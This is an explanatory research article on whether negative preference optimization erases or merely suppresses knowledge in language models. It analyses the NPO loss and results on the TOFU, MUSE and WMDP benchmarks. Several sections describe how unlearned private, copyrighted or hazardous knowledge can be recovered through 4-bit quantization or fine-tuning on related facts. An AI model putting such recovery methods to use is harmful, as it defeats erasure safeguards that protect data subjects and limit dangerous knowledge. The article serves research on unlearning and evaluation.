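# Whether negative preference optimization removes knowledge from a language model or only suppresses it

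## What is negative preference optimization, and what would it mean for it to remove knowledge?

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a fine-tuning method meant to make a language model forget chosen parts of its training data. It belongs to machine unlearning, a field that grew out of privacy law and now also covers copyright and security. Language models memorize some of their training text, which can include a private person's details, a novel still under copyright, or information useful for planning a biological attack. A developer could remove such material by deleting it from the training data and retraining the model from scratch, but for a large model this costs too much to do for every request. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up).

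Whether NPO achieves that result is disputed. When a model stops answering a question, it may have lost the answer, or the answer may still be stored in the weights. The two cases can look the same from the model's responses, but the difference matters a lot to a person who has asked a company to erase their data, and to a company that publishes its weights, since anyone who downloads them can try to recover the answer.

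### The unlearning task

Unlearning starts with an original model, trained on some body of data. The forget set is the part of that data the model should forget, and the retain set is the rest, whose knowledge the model should keep. The standard of success is a retrained model, which is trained on the retain set alone and so never learned from the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematization of research on unlearning, defines the goal as finding, among the models a method can reach, the one whose output distribution is closest to the retrained model's.

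In experiments, researchers usually make the retrained model by fine-tuning an existing pretrained model, which takes less compute than training from scratch. They fine-tune two copies, one on both the forget and retain sets to make the original model, and one on the retain set alone to make the retrained model. The forget set contains material the pretrained model did not already know, and the two models differ only in whether they were trained on it.

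Ren and colleagues state the goal in terms of a model's outputs. Two models can give the same outputs to every question in a test and still differ internally, and most of the argument about NPO is about this possibility.

### The loss

Before NPO, the usual unlearning method was gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction loss, which is the penalty for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, training keeps raising it, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) named this catastrophic collapse and proposed NPO as a fix.

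They took the idea from direct preference optimization, a way of training a model on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half. Each answer in the forget set plays the part of a rejected answer, and no preferred answer stands beside it. The loss is

L(θ) = (2/β) · E[ log( 1 + ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^β ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the forget set and y is its recorded answer. θ stands for the weights being trained, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to y given x. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the original model. E is the average over the forget set. β is a positive number, often 0.1, that controls how sharply the loss responds to the ratio of the two probabilities.

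The loss is high when the answer to be forgotten is about as likely as it was at the start, and it falls as the answer becomes less likely. At the start the ratio is 1, and with β at 0.1 the loss is about 13.9. If training cuts the probability of an answer a thousandfold, the loss for that answer drops to about 8.1, and after a millionfold cut it drops to about 4.5. The loss approaches zero but never goes below it. Training also lowers each answer's probability less strongly as that probability falls, which slows the collapse. As β approaches zero, this weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

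Few people use NPO without a retain loss, a second term meant to protect the model's other behaviour. This term is either ordinary training on the retain set (papers label this GDR or RT) or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set (KLR). *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that includes three of NPO's four authors, introduces a variant called SimNPO. It drops the comparison with the original model and averages the log-probability over the length of the answer.

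### TOFU and the original claim

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors do not exist, no pretrained model knows about them. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors).

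The main score, forget quality, takes two steps. The first is a truth ratio for each forgotten question. One question concerns the genre in which an author named Carmen Montenegro writes, and the right answer is historical fiction. The test compares the probability of a paraphrase of the right answer with the average probability of five wrong answers in the same wording, romance for instance:

truth ratio = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the paraphrased right answer)

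with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the fact favours the right answer and gets a low ratio. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw.

The second step collects the truth ratios for the whole forget set from the unlearned and retrained models, and compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between their cumulative curves. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A high value means the test does not detect a difference between the models, and a very low one means the unlearned model still behaves differently from one never trained on the forget set. Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B model trained on everything with one trained without the 10% forget set, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Zhang and colleagues count anything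 above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The benchmark's other score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model still answers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts, so one very low measurement is enough to pull it close to zero.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, Zhang and colleagues found that several methods scored above 0.05 when the task was to forget 1% of the data, but only the NPO methods did at 5%. At 10%, every method not based on NPO scored below 0.05, and only NPO with a retain loss stayed above it while largely keeping the model's utility. This combination also passed at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its score dropped to about 0.001 with the standard weighting but recovered when they weighted the retain term five times as heavily.

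This result has held up as a finding about outputs. Fan and colleagues reran the 5% task and measured a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO with a retain loss and 0.99 for SimNPO. Utility was 0.57 for NPO and 0.58 for SimNPO, compared with 0.62 for the retrained model.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with a small sample, and the 1% task has only 40 questions. Zhang and colleagues also plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which makes all of them look better. This affects NPO least, because its score levels off after rising, while gradient ascent's falls sharply.

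When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2, forget quality improved along with utility. That is odd if forget quality tracks how much the model has lost, since the retain term does nothing to the forgotten facts. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence templates while the NPO term spoils the specific facts, so the model answers as the retrained model would, in fluent sentences with the wrong names. Forget quality measures that resemblance, so it cannot show whether the right names are still somewhere in the weights, and Zhang and colleagues did not claim that it could. They left harder scenarios, including adversarial prompts, to future work.

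*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses this score to measure forgetting. It applies the same test against a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, and describes that model as an approximation of the ideal outcome.

### MUSE and WMDP

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), one of two other benchmarks that recur in research on NPO, uses real text instead of invented biographies. Its News part uses BBC articles from after August 2023, which are too recent to be in the original training data of the Llama-2 model that has to learn and then forget them. In the Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan wiki about it, so the model should lose the novels but keep general knowledge of their world.

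MUSE has two scores for forgetting. For VerbMem, the tester gives the model the opening of a forgotten passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the real one. For KnowMem, the tester puts questions about the text and measures how much the model's answers overlap with the right ones. Lower means more forgetting on both. The same question score on the retain set serves as the measure of utility, where higher is better. A further score, PrivLeak, shows whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. Lee and colleagues report the following:

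| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: utility | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with GDR | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO with KLR | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

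The retrained model never saw the forgotten articles, but it still scores 33.1 on questions about them because some answers can be guessed and answers get credit for words they share with the correct one. An unlearned model that scores 30 on News may therefore retain no knowledge of the forgotten articles, while a score of zero is a warning sign. NPO alone scores zero everywhere, including on the retain set, so the model is broken.

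In the row for NPO with GDR on News, the model has almost stopped reciting the articles but still answers questions about them nearly as well as the original does. Its outputs still show most of that knowledge, so an experiment that later "recovers" it has not recovered much. How much an attack brings back depends on how much the unlearning removed from the outputs, which for NPO varies widely with the retain term and the dataset.

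The third benchmark, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to cover knowledge close to hazardous information without including the hazardous information itself. *TULIP* (2026) describes the version now in use as having 3,668 questions. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a successful method should lower accuracy towards that figure while leaving scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, unchanged. Models learn this material in pretraining, which nobody reruns to check an unlearning method, so WMDP studies usually have no retrained model to compare with and use chance accuracy instead.

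### Removal and suppression

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Some methods aim to eliminate knowledge from the model, while others only restrict its output and accept that the knowledge may remain. They place NPO in the first group, as a variant of gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse training. But they know of no theory that guarantees methods of this family remove knowledge, and no direct experimental evidence that they do.

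A strict definition of removal comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine a second world in which the answer is 1949, and a model that goes through training and unlearning there. If the unlearning has removed the fact, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world the model came from. In symbols,

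I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, treated as a random variable, θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Researchers cannot calculate that quantity for a real model, so they try to recover the information instead. This gives two working definitions. Suppression means that the model stops giving the information under ordinary questioning, but someone can recover it from the weights without supplying it again. Removal means that researchers can recover no more of the information from the unlearned model than from the retrained model by any method that doesn't supply it. Such methods include rounding the weights to 4 bits and fine-tuning on different facts.

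The test facts must be withheld from fine-tuning because fine-tuning could teach them to the model anew. If a researcher fine-tunes an unlearned model on twenty forgotten facts and it can then answer questions about those twenty, the result doesn't show that it had retained them, since a model never trained on them before would have learned them too. The speed of relearning might still be informative, but Deeb and Roger point out that a number of training steps means little without a baseline. They instead split the forgotten facts at random into two groups, fine-tune the model on the first and test it on the second. If unlearning left the model with a general tendency to withhold the forgotten facts, training on the first group can remove that tendency, and the model can then answer questions about the second group too.

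This works only if knowing some of the facts does not help with the others. Deeb and Roger checked this condition using invented names and random birth years. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the second group after training on the first, not far above chance. TOFU meets the condition less well because its twenty answers about a single author can overlap.

Even a test that withholds the facts needs the retrained model as a control, because a strong enough attack can put knowledge into a model. Ren and colleagues discuss attacks that directly optimize the numerical vectors a model receives as input. Such an attack can make a model produce nearly any text, including text it has never seen. If the same attack also produces the fact from the retrained model, its success on the unlearned model doesn't show whether unlearning removed the fact.

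Removal can be partial. Deeb and Roger measure it with a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the withheld facts after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. They tested gradient ascent with a retain term, training on random wrong answers, and RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal activations. They did not test NPO. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate exceeded 88% for all three methods. For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, it stayed below 35% for the first two methods. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, so a rate below 35% may be close to complete removal.

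The same method can thus appear to suppress one kind of fact and nearly remove another. TOFU and MUSE both use fine-tuning to teach the model their facts, and Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added this way is shallower and easier to erase. If they are right, good results for NPO on those two benchmarks may not carry over to what a model learned in pretraining.

A successful recovery, checked against a retrained model, is enough to show that some of the information stayed, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack did not work. Deeb and Roger say their own method has this limit, because fine-tuning on some facts might not release the others if unlearning had hidden each fact in a separate part of the network.

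## Does the NPO loss ask for anything beyond a lower output probability?

For each forgotten answer, the NPO loss is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before unlearning. The loss depends on the model only through r, so it has no term for the model's hidden states (the vectors that each layer passes to the next), other wordings of the answer, or related facts. A weight change that erases a fact and one that only blocks it from reaching the output give the same loss if they lower r equally. This is the main theoretical reason to expect NPO to suppress knowledge instead of removing it, but its strength depends on how training with this loss affects the rest of the network.

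### How the pressure on each answer fades

The gradient of the loss shows what NPO does at each training step. The derivative of log(1 + r^β) with respect to log r is β · r^β / (1 + r^β), and the factor 2/β in front cancels the β. What remains is a weight,

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

which multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Gradient ascent has the same gradient with W fixed at 1. At the start r is 1, so W is also 1, and the first step of NPO is exactly a gradient ascent step. After that, W falls along with r. With β at 0.1, the numbers are:

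| Log of r | Answer's probability relative to the start | W | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| −10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| −20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| −50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.013 | 0.13 |

With β at 0.1 and a log-ratio of −50, about 99% of the loss is gone, and W, the size of the gradient on that answer relative to gradient ascent, is about 1/75, or 0.013. W depends only on the product of β and the log-ratio, so with a larger β, a smaller drop in the answer's probability shrinks the gradient by the same factor. With β at 0.5, W reaches 0.013 at a log-ratio of −10.

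Training does not necessarily stop as W falls. Zhang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if W shrank equally for every answer, the steps would stay about as long as before. A falling W mostly changes the balance of each update, giving a larger share to the answers whose probability has dropped least and to the retain loss, if there is one. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate steadily after the first of ten epochs, which ends training whatever the value of W.

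### What a drop of 50 leaves open

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), so the log-probabilities add up. Suppose the log-probability of a 20-token answer has dropped by 50 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Every token could have lost 2.5 nats, which leaves each about a twelfth as likely as before. Or the one token that names the author's genre could have lost 45 nats, and the other nineteen about a quarter of a nat each. The NPO loss is 0.13 in both cases. In the second case, the model has become unable to write one word in one place but has otherwise hardly changed.

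The loss also depends on the length of the answer. The log-probability of a 100-token passage falls by 50 nats if each token loses half a nat. A token that started at a probability of 0.98 would still have 0.59, so a model that always picks the likeliest token would recite the passage unchanged. Actual NPO runs often go well past this point, as the near-zero recitation scores on MUSE show. SimNPO avoids the dependence on length by averaging over tokens, but its loss can still fall when only a few tokens become less likely.

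Training favors some of these outcomes over others, even though the loss does not. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If the recorded token has probability p, the slope of the NPO loss with respect to its logit is W · (1 − p), where W is the weight NPO gives to the whole answer. A token the model is nearly certain of therefore barely moves at first. A less certain token moves faster, and for a given W the push on it grows as p falls. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces much of gradient ascent's damage to this pattern, in which the tokens the model has already forgotten get the strongest push. W is the same for every token in an answer, so it doesn't correct the imbalance between them. Much of the drop in the answer's probability under NPO therefore probably comes from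 places where the sentence could easily have gone another way, and those need not be the places that contain the fact.

Training that targets only a few positions in each answer can also be enough to make a model resemble the retrained one on forget quality, the usual test. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called PALU, based on the observation that the first few tokens of a sensitive phrase usually decide the rest. PALU flattens the scores of the most likely candidates at those positions and keeps predictions for the ordinary words of the answer close to the original model's. On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, it reached a forget quality of 0.71 and a utility of 0.62, compared with 0.63 and 0.59 for NPO. PALU uses a different loss, so this result is not evidence about what NPO changes.

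### How far the model moves

Zhang and colleagues proved that after t steps, a model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to t under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to log t under NPO. Their proof applies to a two-class logistic classifier, which is much simpler than a language model, trained by plain gradient descent on a forget set whose examples overlap very little.

Once an answer's log-probability has dropped by d, the weight W is close to 2e^(−βd), so each further unit of drop takes longer than the one before by a constant factor. The drop therefore grows logarithmically, roughly as (1/β) · log t.

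The theorem cannot settle whether NPO erases anything, because it measures distance by how much the model's scores on the forgotten examples have changed, and a logistic classifier has no hidden layers where a fact could remain. It does suggest that NPO stops closer to the original model than gradient ascent does after the same number of steps, so more of the original is likely to be intact. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on TOFU's 10% task when they measured the divergence between the unlearned and original models' predictions on the forget set. The divergence exploded under gradient ascent but grew slowly and settled at a moderate level under NPO.

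However, a model can stay close to the original and still lose the facts if a model without them is also close by. That may be the case on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on facts about invented authors for five epochs, then ran unlearning for ten at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A change no larger than the one that stored the facts could in principle remove them. There is less reason to think such a small change could remove knowledge from pretraining, which a model picks up over a far longer run and from many sources.

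### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities for the next token must sum to one, so lowering the recorded token's probability raises the probability of other tokens. If the probability moves to a rewording of the true answer, the model plainly still has the fact. If it moves to a plausible wrong answer, the output alone does not show whether the fact is still stored.

In the simplest case, training lowers only the logit of the recorded token. The other tokens then gain probability in proportion to what they already had. If a model gives "English" 0.90, "Mandarin" 0.06 and "French" 0.01, and training drives "English" to zero, "Mandarin" rises to 0.60 and "French" to 0.10. Zhai and colleagues point out that lowering one token's probability therefore need not make the model uncertain. The probability may concentrate on another token, such as a close synonym.

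In practice the gradient also changes the other logits, which makes the outcome more extreme. A step of gradient ascent lowers the recorded token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the recorded token starts at a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives start at 0.4 and 0.1, one step of size 1 moves them to 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11, and a second moves them to 0.11, 0.80 and 0.09. The more likely alternative has doubled in probability and the less likely one has fallen below its starting value, although neither was the training target. NPO multiplies each step by W, which stays above 0.9 throughout this example when β is 0.1, so the result is nearly the same.

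Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. The theory guarantees that a single step lowers the probability of the penalized token and raises that of the most likely alternative. The effect is stronger when the model's distribution has a sharp peak and when the penalized token was already unlikely. The theory assumes that only the last layer learns and that its input features stay fixed. In a real network, every layer learns, and a step on one prompt also changes the answers to others.

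Some evidence suggests that the effect persists throughout an NPO run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on TOFU's 5% task for 70 steps, using NPO without a retain loss. They collected the final model's responses to held-out prompts, then calculated whether the NPO update at each checkpoint, saved every ten steps, would make those responses more likely. It did at every checkpoint, even though the NPO loss doesn't specify a replacement answer.

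Some of this is expected, since a training run has to move towards wherever it finishes, but it doesn't always happen. In direct preference optimization, the same team found that the rejected half showed no clear push towards the final responses on prompts like those in training. This contrast is also a reason for caution about NPO with a retain loss, where the second term may partly determine where the model ends up.

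None of this shows whether the alternatives that gain probability are rewordings of the true answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, using TOFU's 10% task and starting from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. One question asks which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in. The original model answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, the model replied "She mainly writes in English," even though the probability score for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

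This single case is weak evidence, because a model that knew nothing about the author might also guess English. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a systematic comparison. They sampled many responses from the original model and sorted them into bands by likelihood, with the top fifth as the high band. Another language model then judged how close in meaning the responses were to the original answers. Those in the high band were closest. The NPO model's responses scored only slightly below that band and above the middle one, and they were considerably closer to the original answers than the retrained model's. Because the retrained model is the control, guessing and shared sentence patterns cannot easily explain the gap.

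They also tracked the probabilities of the three bands during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the close paraphrases in the high band more likely and the target answers less likely. Under gradient ascent, the probability of the paraphrases later collapsed along with the rest of the model, but under NPO it held. Li and colleagues conclude that NPO systematically suppresses exact matches and leaves answers with overlapping meaning. This part of the experiment shows where the probability went under the two unlearning methods, but it did not track the retrained model, so it does not show how likely the same paraphrases would be for a model that never saw the authors.

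The same paper also reports a result more favourable to NPO. Li and colleagues combined four measures of forgetting, including the probability of a paraphrased answer, into one score, where higher means more forgotten. On the 10% task with the same small model, NPO with a retain loss scored 0.58, equal to the retrained model, while the original model scored 0.09. With an 8-billion-parameter model and only 1% of the data to forget, NPO scored 0.31 and the retrained model 0.53. Li and colleagues consider such scores misleading and trust the judge more. But the disagreement between the scores and the judge means that estimates of how much meaning NPO leaves behind depend on the measure, so tests with rephrased questions are stronger evidence than the loss.

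Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, found that the probability a token loses in unlearning can go to different places. They listed the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning, on questions about invented people's private details. In a Llama-2 model whose distribution had several peaks, NPO moved the second-ranked token into first place, which they warn can still give a sensitive response. Gradient ascent went on to suppress the next candidates until the probability was scattered over random tokens. They call the pattern a "probability seesaw." In a Gemma model with one dominant peak and no strong runner-up, unlearning spread the probability over random tokens directly.

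This analysis added a retain loss to plain NPO, along with a procedure called SURE, which at each step updates only the parameters that seem most relevant to forgetting. On the private questions, this model's answers scored 1.11 out of 5 for fluency, so it mostly produced broken text. With the KLR drift penalty as its retain loss and without SURE, NPO scored 4.65. Xu and colleagues did not compare against a retrained model either. Their result supports the squeezing effect as a description of what happens to tokens, but a runner-up token can just as easily begin a wrong address as another way of writing the right one.

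Whether an answer stays true after NPO lowers its probability may depend on which tokens the drop affects. If the alternatives are "typically" and "mainly", the next most likely token preserves the fact, but if they are "historical" and "romance", it changes the fact. The NPO loss does not distinguish between these cases, so the squeezing effect can produce either a true paraphrase or a fluent false statement.

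### Where in the network the change happens

Suppression could happen near the output, with the early layers retrieving the fact as before and the last layers blocking it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues provide relevant evidence from an analysis of NPO on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B. At each step, they computed the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some set of data. They call this the G-effect. A large negative value on the forget set means the step makes the answers in that set much harder to predict, and a negative value on other data means the step damages the model's predictions there.

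NPO's values were much smaller than gradient ascent's on both sets of data, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as weaker unlearning with less damage. They also found that W fell quickly from 1 towards 0 and tended to be largest for examples whose removal did little harm to other knowledge. Those examples also contributed less to the forgetting, which helps explain why NPO is both gentler and weaker.

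NPO still did a lot of damage in their benchmark, which also used the KLR penalty. They measured extraction strength, a score for how much of the training text is still encoded in the model. On the 5% task, NPO cut it from 0.77 to 0.08 for answers the model was meant to forget, but also from 0.83 to 0.17 for answers it should have kept. A variant that applies the NPO weight to each token separately did better, with 0.02 for the first group and 0.50 for the second. However, its forget quality, which measures how close a model is to the retrained model, was no better than before unlearning.

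The G-effect was strongest in the lower third of the network and weaker further up. The effect in the output layer was also large under gradient ascent, but negligible under NPO. So NPO does not work mainly by adjusting the final layer, and the simplest version of the patch explanation is probably wrong.

The facts may still be in the lower layers despite this. A change there could garble a stored fact, or it could alter how the model reads the question, so that it no longer looks the fact up. The dot product would be large in both cases, because it measures the effect on the prediction loss, which depends on the output. Xu and colleagues prompted their NPO model with the start of a sentence about a man's mailing address and read off the most likely token at each layer. The word "address" came up before the twentieth layer, but after that layer the model produced only a repeated "at". This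 is one prompt to one badly damaged model, but it shows that the early layers can still respond sensibly to the subject even when the effect measured there is large.

### From the loss to suppression

Many settings of a model's weights make an answer improbable. NPO training starts from the original model and follows the slope of the loss, so it is likely to reach a nearby setting that suppresses the answer before it reaches one that lacks the fact. Once the answer is improbable, W is small and the loss does little to change the weights further. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proves that information can remain in a hidden state when the output barely responds to the direction that encodes it.

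The weak step in the argument is its reliance on the weight W. Gradient ascent has no such weight and its loss has no floor, but it also targets only output probability. For any single answer, the NPO and gradient ascent gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The bounded loss explains why NPO stops lowering an answer's probability and which answers it favours, but not where in the network the change occurs. If NPO suppresses knowledge because its loss concerns only outputs, then gradient ascent should do the same, and running it longer would not obviously help. Deeb and Roger found that gradient ascent with a retain term left most pretraining facts recoverable but few of the invented birthdays. Both cases used the same kind of loss, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference.

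Although the NPO loss concerns only outputs, training on it can change more than the outputs. Ordinary training also works only on the probability of the next token, with no term for hidden states, paraphrases or related facts, yet it stores knowledge that a model can use in new wordings. The gradient of an output loss passes back through every layer, and its effect on them depends on how the model holds the fact, on the data in the forget and retain sets, and on settings such as the learning rate. Since an output loss can store a fact in the weights, it can in principle also remove one. The form of the NPO loss makes suppression more likely than removal, but only an attempt to recover the facts from the trained weights can show which happened.

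## Why do forgotten facts return when the model is rounded to 4 bits?

One way to check whether forgotten facts remain in a model's weights is to round the weights. People routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware, since a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that proposed NPO, found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding can also undo unlearning. Several of their NPO models that had stopped reproducing forgotten text did so again after being rounded to 4 bits.

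### How rounding treats a small update

Round-to-nearest quantization takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value among them, and replaces every weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With N bits, the spacing and the rounded weight are

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ)

If the largest weight is 0.4, the rounded values are 0.05 apart at 4 bits and about 0.003 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning raises one weight from 0.060 to 0.061. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.05, so the update disappears. At 8 bits, they round to different values, 0.0594 and 0.0625, so the update remains.

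Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning with a retain loss and a low learning rate changes the weights very little, so the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. NPO's slow drift from the original model fits this account. A weight change shows up after rounding if it carries the weight past the midpoint between two grid values, as Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. With a step of 0.05, for example, an update of 0.001 can move a weight from 0.0745, which rounds to 0.05, to 0.0755, which rounds to 0.10. Zhang, Wang and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that the change must exceed a full step.

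If the weights are spread evenly between rounding midpoints, the share that cross a midpoint equals the size of the update divided by the rounding step. An update of 0.001 therefore changes the rounded value of about 2% of the weights at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits.

The 2% of weights that change each move by a full step of 0.05, fifty times the size of the update. Averaged over all the weights, the change is 0.001, equal to the original update. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) uses this result to argue that small updates normally survive coarse rounding if they are spread over many weights. If 4,096 updates of 0.001 all push a neuron's output in the same direction, their total after rounding is about 4.1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Rounding should therefore make the effect of unlearning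 noisier without removing it.

So the small size of NPO's updates does not by itself explain why forgotten text returns. But the calculation assumes that a weight's chance of being updated does not depend on its position on the grid, which was probably false in the best-known experiment.

### The 2024 experiment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the MUSE benchmark and its published original and retrained models. They trained unlearned models with gradient ascent and with NPO, each alone and with each of two retain losses (GDR and KLR). Training ran for ten epochs on News and five on Books, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They then rounded each unlearned model to 8 bits and to 4 bits. They also rounded the original and retrained models to 4 bits, which matters because rounding damages any model's memory to some extent. The table gives each score before and after 4-bit rounding.

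| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: utility | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
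| NPO with GDR | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO with KLR | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

The clearest case is NPO with KLR on News. Before rounding, its scores for reciting the articles and answering questions about them were close to the retrained model's. After rounding, they were 34.1 and 53.7, almost the same as the rounded original model's 34.2 and 54.4. Its utility also rose, so a general recovery of ability could explain part of the gain, but it cannot explain all of it, because the rounded retrained model had similar utility and scored only 18.5 and 36.0.

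The model trained on News using NPO with GDR gives good evidence about recitation but not about question answering. Before rounding, it could still answer many of the questions, with a KnowMem of 46.1 against the retrained model's 33.1, so there was little left to recover. The model that Lee and colleagues trained with this method could also still answer many of the questions before rounding.

On Books, recitation is again the stronger evidence. The rounded original and rounded retrained models are 72 points apart on VerbMem, and NPO with GDR rose from almost nothing to 66.0 after rounding. On KnowMem the same two models are only 13 points apart, so it is hard to tell recovered knowledge from guessing. NPO with GDR scored 31.9 on that measure after rounding, three points above the unrounded retrained model.

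The paper also reports inconsistent full-precision figures for Books. For NPO with GDR, a later table that tests a remedy gives starting scores of 3.2 for VerbMem and 27.4 for KnowMem, compared with 0.4 and 13.4 in the earlier table. For NPO with KLR, it gives 22.6 and 22.7, compared with 12.4 and 13.7. The 4-bit figures are identical in both tables. If the later starting values are right, rounding raised KnowMem for NPO with GDR by 4.5 points instead of 18.5. The rise in VerbMem is more than 60 points with either set of values.

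The results for NPO alone are harder to interpret. The model was already broken before rounding and scored zero on everything. Rounding partly restored both its utility and its forget-set scores, but on both datasets the forget-set scores stayed below those of the rounded retrained model. A model that had never seen the articles could score 16.2 and 25.4, so these numbers do not show that forgotten content returned.

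The privacy score, PrivLeak, suggests that traces of the articles survived in the plain NPO model. A score near zero means a model is similar to the retrained one on this measure, and the original News model scores −99.8. Rounding changed the plain NPO model's score from 14.5 to −71.6, while the rounded retrained model scored −2.2. The rounded NPO model's predictions could therefore still be used to identify the articles it had trained on, although it could not recite them especially well.

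Rounding to 8 bits changed little. NPO with KLR on News scored 17.0 and 37.2 on the two forgetting measures, compared with 16.6 and 36.6 before rounding. This is expected with a finer grid, since far more weights cross a midpoint and the rounding noise is smaller.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose rounded weights that preserve the model's outputs. They reported these tests only for News, where the results were close to those of simple rounding. NPO with KLR scored 32.8 and 51.1 under GPTQ and 31.6 and 52.0 under AWQ.

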